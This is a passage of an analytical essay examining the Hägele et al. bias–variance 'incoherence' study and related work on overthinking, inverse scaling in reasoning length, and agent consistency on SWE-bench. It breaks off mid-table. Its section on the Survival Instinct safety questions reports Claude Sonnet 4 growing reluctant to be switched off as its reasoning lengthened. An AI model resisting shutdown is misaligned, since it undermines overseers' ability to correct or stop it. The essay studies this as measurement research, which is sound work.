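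*From Small to Large* (2026) examined medical exam questions that all twelve of its models had missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer, one that the answer key marked wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the questions without seeing the models' answers. It found a problem with the question or key in 59 cases, and in 45 its own answer matched the one the models shared. Clinicians have not yet reviewed these judgements, and Claude could share the other models' misconceptions. Agreement between different models also differs from agreement between runs of one model. Still, the result is a good reason to check the key before interpreting a consistent "error" as a wrong belief, let alone a wrong goal.

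Software tests can have a similar fault. If a unit test rejects correct repairs, even a good model may never pass it, and all of the resulting error is bias. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. It also criticises the design of SWE-bench Verified, which Hägele and colleagues used. Grading software can also reject correct answers. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". A model that always writes the dollar sign would appear biased, and one that sometimes leaves it out would appear inconsistent.

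### A large share of a small error

Even with perfect answer keys, the variance share doesn't measure the size of the error. RobertM, in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagined a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. Variance makes up at least 99.9% of its error, so by this measure the model is almost completely incoherent. RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals against their interests. He also pointed out that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same output, would count as extremely coherent.

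One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the study measured. The author distinguished this from accuracy and from whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. On this view, a ratio near 1 for a very accurate model is not a defect, because the ratio describes the type of error, not how often the model makes errors. The author also accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

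The reply is right about the ratio's purpose, but on tasks with two outcomes the ratio doesn't separate the type of error from the error rate. On a single task of this kind, it equals the success rate. RobertM's practical point also still holds, because anyone who wants to know how much repeated error to expect needs the bias itself. A model whose Bias² and variance are both 0.1 has an error-incoherence of only 0.5, but its Bias² is 100,000 times that of a model with a Bias² of 10⁻⁶.

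Another commenter replied to the rock example that the study is meant to project what happens at high levels of capability, so the behaviour of minimally capable objects is not a strong objection to its measure. This seems fair for rocks, but the study also covers small language models. A small model that chose option A for every question would have an error-incoherence of 0 because it lacked ability, not because it had a consistent aim. Low error-incoherence in a weak model may therefore mean only that the model fails in a fixed way.

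### Temperature, answer options and unreadable replies

The researcher's settings also affect the variance share. Temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours the most likely tokens. Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3 at 0.6, the setting recommended for its reasoning mode. At a temperature of 0 and with one fixed prompt, nearly every run would be the same, so almost all of the error would be bias, even though the model's training had not changed. Comparisons between models are therefore safest when the sampling settings are the same or when the researcher has tested several.

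The number of answer options matters because it limits how much wrong answers can differ. A model that is right in half of its runs has a Brier variance share of 0.5 on a two-option question. On a four-option question, its share rises to 0.67 if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. A model that guesses blindly has a share of 0.5 however many options there are. Variance shares for two-option safety questions and four-option science questions are therefore not directly comparable.

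When the software could not extract an answer from a model's reply, Hägele and colleagues gave every option the same probability. In their comparisons of open-weight model families, this affected Llama 3 and Gemma 3 but not Qwen3. If a model answers a four-option question correctly in half of its runs and gives an unreadable reply in the other half, its Brier share is 0.5, but its KL share is almost 1. If all of its replies are unreadable, both shares are 0. Time limits can have a similar effect on SWE-bench. An agent that runs out of time in every attempt gets the same test results each time, so its error is all bias, even if it tried something different in each run.

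### What to report beside the ratio

A study should report Bias² and variance separately, in absolute terms, so that readers can tell whether the variance share rose because variance grew or because bias shrank. For one-letter answers, the Brier values are more useful than the KL values, because the size of the KL terms depends on the smoothing constant. Hägele and colleagues plot bias and variance separately for many of their experiments.

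A study should also publish the distribution of success rates over tasks, for example as a chart of how many questions the model answered correctly in 0, 1, 2, and so on, up to 30 of its runs. Hägele and colleagues count the GPQA questions on which an answer changed at least once, but that count puts a question with one stray answer in 30 in the same group as a question the model gets right half of the time. The full distribution would distinguish Model A from Model C. It would also show which questions a model never gets right, and those are the ones whose answer keys most need checking.

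## Do errors vary more on questions that take longer reasoning?

On GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, every model in the central study had higher error-incoherence on the questions it reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's samples on each one, divided them into groups of equal size and calculated a pooled variance share for each group.

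The share rose more steeply in some model families than in others. Within Qwen3, small and large models had nearly the same share at a given length, although the large ones answered more questions correctly. The researchers also fitted a regression that predicted error-incoherence from reasoning length and model size. Length had the stronger influence on both GPQA and MMLU. The effect of length was not due to size, because the larger models reasoned for about as many tokens as the smaller ones.

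On GPQA, questions that took longer reasoning had more repeated error (bias) and more variable error (variance), and variance grew faster. Suppose that Bias² rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and variance from 0.1 to 0.4. Variance's share of the error then rises from 0.33 to 0.57, but the repeated error has also grown by half. A rising variance share therefore doesn't show that consistent mistakes become rarer on long problems.

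The share rose with both the KL and the Brier measures, whether the models answered in letters or stated probabilities. Stating probabilities is the more demanding test of the trend, because a model can then express uncertainty without being inconsistent.

In a revised summary of their study, Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that errors on long tasks are variance-dominated. RobertM rejected most of the study's conclusions in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, but accepted that it could have honestly reported that incoherence rises with task length. The rise is better supported than the label "variance-dominated", because variance can make up more than half of the error in a set of 30 answers by the KL measure and less than half in the same set by the Brier measure.

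### The safety questions

The multiple-choice safety questions gave a similar but noisier result. The study's main chart for them covers questions about a model's desire to survive, where the share of error due to variance rose with reasoning length. The share also rose in the other sets that Hägele and colleagues plotted, but they left out sets without a noticeable trend. This probably makes the effect look more regular than it was, though presumably none of the omitted sets showed a clear fall, since that would have counted as a noticeable trend.

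On a two-option question answered with a letter, the Brier share equals the proportion of samples that give the approved answer. The lower the share for a group of questions, the more of its error comes from questions on which the model nearly always gives the disapproved answer, rather than questions on which its answers vary. So when the models gave disapproved answers after little reasoning, they tended to give them consistently. A safety tester should probably worry more about those answers than about inconsistent ones, although a model that consistently misreads a question would produce the same pattern.

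Hägele and colleagues picked the question about being disconnected because it is an extreme case of wavering, with Claude Sonnet 4 switching between A and B on almost every sample. Yet an even split between the two letters would give a Brier share of only 0.5.

For the open-ended version, the researchers plotted the variance of each question's reply embeddings against the average reasoning length and fitted a line for each model. This time they showed every set of questions, and with few exceptions the lines sloped upwards, meaning that a model's replies tended to vary more on questions it reasoned about for longer.

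One weakness of this result is that the researchers measured reasoning length by counting all the tokens a model produced, including its reply. A question that invites a long reply therefore counts as one that needs long reasoning, and long replies may differ more in wording even when they express the same view. Comparing only replies of similar length would show how much of the trend remains.

### Long reasoning marks hard questions

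Accuracy on GPQA fell as average reasoning length rose, so sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and use length as a stand-in for task complexity. Models from different companies tended to reason for longer on the same questions, which suggests that length partly reflects the question itself. Length doesn't match human judgements of difficulty well, because average reasoning length was about the same in the three hardest of GPQA's human-labelled difficulty categories.

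The sorted results therefore can't show that long reasoning causes answers to vary. A model's uncertainty about a question could cause both, just as a student who is unsure about an exam question may spend longer on it and might also answer differently on another day.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the result trivially obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that there is no reason to expect more coherent misalignment, so mistakes must account for a larger share of the error.

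A mistake that a model repeats in every run is bias, and hard questions can produce plenty of those, so the argument is wrong to treat variance as a count of mistakes and bias as a count of misaligned actions. More mistakes can even lower the variance share, as they did for the imaginary Model C when its success rate fell from 50% to 20% on every question. The fall in accuracy therefore did not guarantee the rise on GPQA. Hägele and colleagues describe the result as "perhaps unsurprising", which seems fair, but confirming it still required measurement.

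A more serious problem is that a few wrong answer keys could produce a rising trend, because they distort the share most where a model makes few real mistakes. In the earlier example, with 5 wrong keys in 100 questions, the measured share was 0.46 at the higher accuracy and 0.53 at the lower one. If a model had the higher accuracy on easy questions and the lower one on hard questions, the measured share would rise from easy to hard, although with correct keys it would fall from 0.95 to 0.60.

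There is no evidence that wrong answer keys had so large an effect on GPQA. One could test this by checking the keys for questions that models answer quickly and almost always get "wrong", then recalculating the trend without the questions whose keys are faulty.

### Comparing long and short answers to the same question

Hägele and colleagues also compared samples within each question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. For every GPQA question, they found the median reasoning length of a model's samples at a fixed budget and split the samples there. With 30 samples, each half has about 15. Both halves contain the same questions with the same answer keys, including any wrong ones.

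Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half for both the frontier models and Qwen3, although accuracy was similar in the two halves. This natural variation in length had a far larger effect on error-incoherence than changes in the reasoning budget.

Answers can become much less consistent without becoming less accurate. The table gives three invented examples.

| Type of question | Shorter half | Longer half | Accuracy in both halves | Brier share, shorter half | Brier share, longer half |
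|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, four options | Every wrong answer is B | Wrong answers spread evenly over three options | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Two questions, two options each | Right in 90% of runs on one, 10% on the other | Right in 60% of runs on one, 40% on the other | 50% | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| One question, two options, stated probabilities | Correct option always gets 0.5 | Correct option gets 0.9 and 0.1 in turn | 50% | 0 | 0.39 |

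In the first case, long reasoning changes which wrong answers the model gives but not how often it is wrong. In the second, it makes the model less accurate on a question it usually gets right and more accurate on one it usually gets wrong, so average accuracy stays the same. In the third, accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. Longer samples put more probability on one option, but not always the same one.

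For one-letter answers, accuracy determines the total Brier error, so if accuracy is equal in the two halves, the half with the higher variance share must have less bias. In the first case, Bias² falls from 0.72 in the shorter half to 0.48 in the longer one. A majority vote among the short samples would choose B, which is wrong, but a vote among the long samples would choose the correct answer because the wrong votes are split three ways.

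Hägele and colleagues call the longer half "natural overthinking", which suggests that the extra reasoning made the answers worse. With letter answers and equal accuracy, it would only have exchanged repeated error for variable error. But with stated probabilities, total error can rise while accuracy stays the same, as it does in the third case, from 0.50 to 0.82. The main GPQA results for the frontier models use stated probabilities. Separate values of bias and variance for the two halves would show whether the longer samples had less repeated error, more variable error, or both.

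### Could the questions themselves explain the pattern?

The median split holds the question constant, but it doesn't vary length experimentally, so something that happens during a run could affect both its length and its answer.

A multiple-choice physics problem might include a wrong option that results from a common slip. A model that makes this slip would find its answer among the options and stop. In other runs, it might make a different error, get a number that isn't listed, recheck its work and eventually choose an option that differs from run to run. Answers would therefore vary only among the long runs. But making the model reason longer in the short runs might not change its answer, because it already has one that seems to fit.

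Some of the difference between the two halves could also come from the prompts. The GPQA samples used ten sets of example questions, and some sets may have led a model to reason for longer than others. If so, the two halves would contain different mixtures of prompts.

One critic of the paper proposed an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short, plausible chain of reasoning can justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. Anyone who reasoned plausibly would then give more varied answers after long reasoning. The similar accuracy of the two halves doesn't rule this out, since the first case in the table fits the explanation exactly.

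The median-split results cover GPQA and SWE-bench but not the two-option safety questions, so the safety questions can't be used to test this explanation. It would be hard to extend to them, because a single sentence can often justify either answer. The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench, where the agents had no answer options to choose from. A broader version of the objection could still hold, though, because a longer working session may also allow a wider range of plausible repairs.

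Even if the critic is right, the results remain useful for prediction, because a developer should still expect a model's errors to vary on questions that need long reasoning. The critic's explanation would mainly undermine conclusions about how the models work. For instance, Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it, but they say they did not investigate the mechanism.

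In one analysis of the reasoning itself, the researchers counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 samples relative to the length of the text, since it often marks the point where a model doubts its last step. Questions with more frequent "Waits" had higher error-incoherence on MMLU, but there was no clear relationship on GPQA. Frequent self-correction therefore doesn't account for the GPQA pattern, at least as measured by this crude count.

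### How to separate length from difficulty

An experiment would have to keep the question fixed while the researcher controls how long the model reasons. Reasoning budgets come close to this. Larger budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence for all the models except Claude Sonnet 4, the opposite of what happened with naturally longer reasoning. But Hägele and colleagues report that Ghosal and colleagues (2025) prolonged reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" and found that outputs became more varied. Both methods probably change more than length. Developers don't publish how their budgets work, and an inserted "Wait" may make a model reconsider a sound answer.

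These results conflict, which is a reason to doubt that length alone makes answers vary. A cleaner test could use an open-weight model, whose reasoning researchers can interrupt. They would assign each run a random limit, such as 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, and ask for an answer when the run reached it. Random assignment would spread the difficult runs evenly across the limits. Researchers would have to keep runs that finished early in their assigned groups, because moving them would bring back selection by length. If error-incoherence rose with the limit on the same questions, longer reasoning would be a cause of the variation.

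Researchers could test the critic's explanation by rewriting the wrong options so that a short argument supports each one about equally well, and then repeating the median split. If the gap between short and long samples disappeared, the original options probably caused it. If the gap remained, something else would have to explain it, perhaps how the models reason.

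## When does longer reasoning make answers worse, and is the added error bias or variance?

Longer reasoning generally improves a model's answers, but on some tasks accuracy falls as the model reasons for longer. This is called *inverse scaling in test-time compute* (the computation a model uses to answer). The added error could be bias, if the model has settled on a wrong answer, or variance, if its answers have become more scattered, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

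Researchers often use *overthinking* to describe longer reasoning that makes answers worse. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses the word in a milder sense, for extra tokens that improve the answer little or not at all. These tokens add time and expense but don't necessarily make the answer worse.

### Natural, prompted and forced length

A fall in accuracy means different things depending on how researchers varied the length of the reasoning. To study *natural length*, they ask the same question several times and compare the runs that happened to be short with the longer ones. Hägele and colleagues did this in their median split and found that the longer runs had similar accuracy but more variable errors. To study *prompted length*, researchers ask the model for more or less reasoning, through an instruction or a budget setting. To study *forced length*, they interfere with the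 reasoning itself, for example by preventing the model from finishing.

Comparing runs by their natural length can't show that extra reasoning does harm, because whatever makes a run long may also make its answer wrong. The median split has the same problem. Prompting for a length or forcing one avoids it, because the researcher chooses the length before the run starts. But a model may not follow the prompt, and an instruction to think harder may change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons. Forced reasoning contains text that the model would not have produced by itself.

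### Tasks on which accuracy fell

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find out when longer reasoning makes answers worse in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Four of them also wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*.

The simplest task, Misleading Math, is a counting exercise. Each question starts with two items, such as an apple and an orange, followed by one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities, that are irrelevant to the count. The model must then say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always 2. The task has 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors.

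To test prompted length, the researchers gave the model a token budget and told it in capital letters that it must use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings. They ran every question three times at each budget and plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens used, because the models followed the budgets only loosely. To test natural length, they left the budget out of the prompt and collected five answers per question. They ranked each question's answers by length, then compared accuracy across ranks, from all the shortest answers to all the longest.

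The other four main tasks used the same procedure:

- Misleading Python asks the same kind of counting question but uses snippets of computer code as distractors.
- Grades Regression asks the model to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from habits such as hours of study and sleep.
- A second version of Grades Regression first shows the model 8 or 16 other students with their real grades.
- Zebra Puzzles are 200 logic puzzles in which the model must work out from a list of clues which person has which property.

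The researchers tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B; and DeepSeek's R1. They called a trend inverse if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. For grade predictions, the typical error had to grow by more than 0.05 points.

They also ran 15 sets of safety questions from the collection that Hägele and colleagues used. Here, "accuracy" is the percentage of answers that the dataset labels as safe. The table gives some of the clearest results, including three from Survival Instinct, a set of questions about being switched off.

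| Task | Model | Kind of length | Accuracy, short reasoning | Accuracy, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | nearly 100% | about 85–90% |
| Misleading Math, five distractors | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |
| Misleading Python | Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Survival Instinct | Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted | 60% | 47% |
| Survival Instinct | o3 | Prompted | 72% | 76% |
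| Survival Instinct | DeepSeek R1 | Prompted | about 71% | about 72% |

The strongest evidence that the extra reasoning itself makes answers worse comes from the Claude models on Misleading Math. Their accuracy fell as their reasoning got longer, both when the prompt set a token budget and when the length varied naturally. It also fell when the prompt let them use less than the whole budget, so the requirement to use every token can't be the only cause.

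R1's fall from 70% to 30% is much larger but harder to interpret. It appeared only when the length of R1's reasoning varied naturally, not when the researchers asked R1 to reason for longer. Perhaps R1 reasoned for longer in the runs where it had already started to calculate with the distractors.

The same doubt applies to the Zebra Puzzles. When reasoning length varied naturally, all nine models did worse in their longer runs. When prompts asked for longer reasoning, the three Claude models and o3-mini did better overall, although the improvement wasn't steady for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The natural-length results therefore don't show that longer reasoning itself made these four models worse at the puzzles.

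Inverse scaling is also far from universal. Gema and colleagues found none on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting question by at most about 2 points. On the counting tasks, o3's accuracy held steady in Misleading Math and rose in Misleading Python when prompts asked for longer reasoning. The researchers built the tasks to find failures, so their results don't measure how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use.

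### Which failures look systematic?

The study reports accuracy and prediction error but does not split either into bias and variance. Accuracy alone often can't show whether added error is bias or variance, as in the example of the imaginary Models A and C. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, with each answer scored 1 or 0. If the model now fails the same 15% of the questions in every run, all of the added error is bias. If it instead fails each question in 15% of its runs, Bias² is about 0.02 and variance is about 0.13.

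When accuracy falls very far, it is clearer that some of the added error is bias. At an average success rate of 70% or 30%, the variance can't exceed 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. R1's error on Misleading Math grew by 0.40 between its shortest and longest runs, so at least 0.19 of the increase must be bias. But this calculation treats all wrong answers as the same. If R1 gave a different wrong number each time, a measure that distinguished between those numbers would find less bias.

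In a variant of Misleading Math, the researchers worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1). In their reasoning, the models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its well-known solution. When the researchers added distractors, accuracy tended to rise, especially for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. A failure that depends on a familiar pattern in the question should recur whenever someone asks it, so this one looks systematic.

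The clearest sign of added bias comes from a task in which models predicted students' grades from their habits. In the real data, hours of study had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions correlated less with study hours and more with sleep and stress. Random scatter would weaken every correlation, so the predictions must have shifted in a particular direction. Some of the added error could still be variance, for instance if one run relied on sleep and the next on stress. Giving the models examples of other students largely removed the problem, except in o3-mini.

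The models look more erratic on the Zebra Puzzles. In the shortest runs, they worked through the clues in order. In the longest, they often tried one arrangement after another and went back over earlier deductions. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models' approach to the same puzzle varies greatly from run to run. But different approaches can lead to the same answer, so this doesn't prove that the answers vary too.

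On the ordinary counting questions, the added error could be variance or bias. The reasoning often started with the distractors, moved to the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. If the final answer depends on where this back-and-forth happens to stop, it will vary between runs. But if a distractor always leads to the same number, the model may give that number every time, which would be bias.

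### The safety questions

On Survival Instinct, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. Without reasoning, the model tended to write that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often expressed reluctance while questioning whether this was a real preference.

A fall of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to be chance. But the researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear, and most of the other safety sets showed flat or noisy results. The fall is therefore evidence about Claude Sonnet 4 on questions about shutdown, not about safety in general.

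The percentages don't show whether Sonnet 4 became firmer in its objections or less consistent in its answers. If every question had the same success rate, Bias² would have risen from 0.16 to 0.28 while variance stayed at about 0.24 or 0.25, so nearly all of the added error would be bias. Suppose instead that the model at first always gave the same answer to any given question, and that longer reasoning made it choose A and B equally often on 26% of the questions, all of which it had previously answered safely. The percentage of safe answers would fall by the same 13 points, but half of the added error would be variance. A developer would want to know which happened, since only the first means that the model has become more consistently opposed to being switched off.

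### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to reason for longer. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait" and made the model continue. They repeated this several times and measured accuracy after each insertion. They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on two sets of harder mathematics problems.

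Accuracy rose at first and then fell as reasoning grew longer. By default, the smallest model used 385 tokens per GSM8K problem and answered 82.2% correctly. Its accuracy reached 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens.

Gema and colleagues found no such fall on GSM8K when they asked Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 to reason for longer. The two results are compatible, because those models used fewer than 1,000 tokens per problem even at the highest budgets, far below the lengths at which the small model got worse. Asking a capable model to reason for longer may not be enough to push it far past the useful length on an easy problem.

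In one published example, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model correctly gave his profit as $70,000, and did so again after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered −$10,000.

Some errors that appear when researchers force a reasoning length come from the method itself. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues ended the reasoning at an exact number of tokens. Asked for the square root of 242 in its simplest form, the model correctly answered 11√2 with 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, its reasoning was cut off in the middle of an equation, and it answered 2. The interruption probably explains this error more than the length of the reasoning does.

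### The variance explanation in numbers

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by growing variance. In their simple model, answers are numbers that form a bell curve around an average, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve, highest at the target. Longer reasoning widens the spread of answers without moving their average. The average reward is:

Average reward = 1 / √(2π(w² + s²)) × exp(−d² / (2(w² + s²)))

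Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the answers, w is the width of the reward curve, and d is the distance between the average answer and the target. A wider spread increases the second factor, because more answers reach the region near the target, but it decreases the first factor, because the answers are spread more thinly.

Suppose the target is 10, the answers average 14 and the reward curve has a width of 1, so d is 4. The table shows the average reward as a percentage of the highest possible reward, and the squared error of the same answers. The last column is for a model whose answers already average 10. These numbers are illustrations, not results from the study.

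| Spread of answers, s | Reward, average answer 14 | Squared error, average answer 14 | Variance / Error, average answer 14 | Reward, average answer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 17 | 0.06 | 71% |
| 2 | 9% | 20 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 4 | 15% | 32 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 8 | 11% | 80 | 0.80 | 12% |
| 16 | 6% | 272 | 0.94 | 6% |

With a spread of 1, almost every answer is near 14 and hardly any are near 10. With a spread of 4, a fair number land near 10. With a spread of 16, most answers are far from 10 in either direction. The reward is highest when w² + s² equals d², here at a spread of about 3.9. If the average answer is already correct, any increase in spread lowers the reward.

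The squared error rises with each row of the table, even while the reward improves. Bias² stays at 16 because the average answer doesn't change, so all of the added error is variance. A model can therefore give more correct answers and still have a larger squared error, because the few extra correct answers don't offset the wrong answers that are further off.

The explanation fits the fall in accuracy better than the rise. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion, produced by randomness instead of better reasoning. But the small model already solved 82.2% of the GSM8K problems, and on most of those a wider spread can only lower accuracy. If the model always solved those problems and never solved the rest, spread alone could raise accuracy to 87.3% only if the model got the unsolved problems right in about 29% of its runs and lost nothing on the others. It seems at least as likely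 that the first few "Waits" led the model to correct real mistakes. If the gain came only from spread, the model's most common answer to each problem would not improve.

To test their explanation, the researchers measured *entropy*, which is 0 when only one answer is possible and grows as probability spreads over more answers. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 between 385 and 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, one of the harder sets, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%.

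This supports the idea that forced reasoning makes answers less certain, but it doesn't measure variance as *The Hot Mess of AI* defines it. Ghosal and colleagues calculated entropy from several answers sampled after each "Wait", all following the same reasoning text, so it leaves out variation between runs that reason differently. Most of the variation between runs normally comes from these differences in reasoning, because a model has usually settled on an answer by the time it stops reasoning.

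The highest entropy values also seem too large to come only from differences between answers. With 78.3% of the answers correct, an entropy of 3.0 would require the other 21.7% to be spread over more than a thousand equally likely wrong answers per problem, even if the entropy is in bits, which gives the lowest count. The entropy probably also includes differences in the wording of the final response, which don't affect whether it is right.

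### Short and long answers to the same question

Some of the largest gaps in accuracy between short and long reasoning come from studies that let the length vary naturally. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 answers per question from four open-weight models and compared the answer with the shortest reasoning, the answer with the longest and one picked at random. The table gives the accuracy of each on three mathematics competitions combined and on GPQA Diamond.

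| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

The largest gap is 34.5 points, for LN-Super-49B on mathematics. The researchers excluded runs that had not finished reasoning, so runs that hit the token limit don't explain the gap.

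On GPQA, the longest answers were clearly worse than randomly chosen ones, while the shortest were only slightly better, and for R1-670B no better. The drop in accuracy seems to be concentrated in unusually long runs. This may be why Hägele and colleagues found similar accuracy in the shorter and longer halves of their samples, since each half mixes a few extreme runs with many ordinary ones. They also tested different models.

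The link between long reasoning and wrong answers also depends on how hard the question is. Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones. On the middle third of GPQA questions by difficulty, wrong answers took more reasoning than correct ones, with QwQ-32B using about 13,000 tokens for wrong answers and 8,900 for correct ones. On the hardest third, they took no more. A long run therefore seems to be a warning sign mainly on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On questions it nearly always gets wrong, the model may just reach the wrong answer sooner when it reasons briefly.

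Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found that the shortest answer isn't always the most accurate. They took 10 answers per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters and ranked them by length. On GSM8K, one model was most accurate in its fourth-shortest answers and the other in its second-shortest. On MATH, a harder set, one model did best in its second-shortest answers and the other in its shortest. Accuracy fell at greater lengths, which may partly be due to the limit of about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so some probably reached the limit before the model could give a final answer.

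According to Su and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) also saw performance rise and then fall as the number of reasoning steps grew, and proved in a theoretical model that a best length exists. But *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which varied length through prompts, reports that a model solves a given question only if its reasoning exceeds a certain number of tokens. Shortening the reasoning for every question would therefore fix some errors and cause others.

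Hassid and colleagues also changed length directly by training copies of one model on the shortest, longest or randomly chosen solutions to the same 1,000 problems. The copy trained on short solutions scored 57.9% on the mathematics competitions, against 56.3% for the random copy and 56.0% for the long one. The short-solution copy used only 5.8% fewer tokens than the random copy, so a large difference was unlikely. Still, the gain was only 1.6 points, and the 34.5-point gap describes which runs go wrong, not how much a model would gain from reasoning less.

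A model's accuracy can also rise while its false answers become more common. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning on factual questions. On the SimpleQA test, reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it also raised the rate of false answers from 29.1% to 48.1%. The model probably gave more false answers because it declined fewer questions. With reasoning, GPT-5 improved on both measures on the same test, so not all models have this problem.

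The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since changed the models and the way they control reasoning, so these figures can't show whether the decline persists in 2026 models.

### Measuring which error has grown

Longer reasoning can add bias or variance. The predictions that increasingly followed sleep and stress are hard to explain without added bias, and the small models' growing uncertainty after many inserted "Waits" suggests added variance. If the researcher collected about 30 independent runs per question at each limit and reported Bias² and variance separately, the earlier experiment with random reasoning limits would also show how much each contributes to a fall in accuracy. Each run should start from the question, because repeated answers to a single reasoning text miss the differences between runs.

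An average over a large test needs far fewer runs per question. When answers count only as right or wrong, the variance is half the rate at which two runs on the same question disagree. Suppose again that accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. If pairs of long runs never disagree, all the added error is bias. If they disagree on 25.5% of questions, variance is about 0.13 and Bias² is about 0.02. Gema and colleagues ran each question three times at every prompted budget, so their data should allow this calculation. Their natural-length comparison doesn't allow it, because it has only one answer per question at each length rank.

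The researcher should also record each answer, because a right-or-wrong score treats all mistakes as the same. The correct answer in Misleading Math is 2. If the most common answer to a question changes from 2 to another number as the reasoning budget grows, the longer reasoning has probably added bias. If the most common answer is still 2 while accuracy falls, most of the error is variance.

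## Are the failures of agents on long tasks consistent from run to run?

On software-repair tasks, agents failed less consistently when the work took more actions. But the longest tasks don't necessarily produce the most erratic results, because an agent that fails every time gets the same score in every run, even if a different mistake causes each failure.

Unlike a model answering a question, an agent changes its situation as it acts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a command fails silently, and the agent treats it as successful and issues further commands that depend on it. If two runs differ in a single early command, the agent may soon be working on different versions of the same program. But feedback can make the runs more alike again, for instance when an error message lets the agent correct its mistake.

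*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's *horizon* as the number of decisions or actions it requires, regardless of which system attempts it. A short task can still produce a long run, for example if an agent repeats a failing command 50 times.

### Software repairs that take more actions

Hägele and colleagues ran o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with a command line as their only tool. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per run. The researchers grouped the tasks by the average number of actions a model took and calculated each group's error-incoherence from the unit-test results.

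Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions for all three models. It started lowest and rose most steeply in o3-mini. It started highest in o4-mini but rose less steeply there. Sorting the tasks by output tokens or by reasoning length gave similar trends. But reasoning length is a poor measure of Sonnet 4's work, because the evaluation software let the model reason only at the start of each session.

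Although o3-mini did badly overall, it fully solved a larger share of the tasks on which it took more actions. Yet on those tasks it also failed a larger share of the unit tests, and its failures were less consistent. A hypothetical task shows how these three patterns can occur together. It has 20 unit tests, of which 18 pass before the agent starts and 2 check the repair.

| What the agent does | Runs that solve the task | Error | Variance / Error |
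|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing in any run | 0% | 0.10 | 0 |
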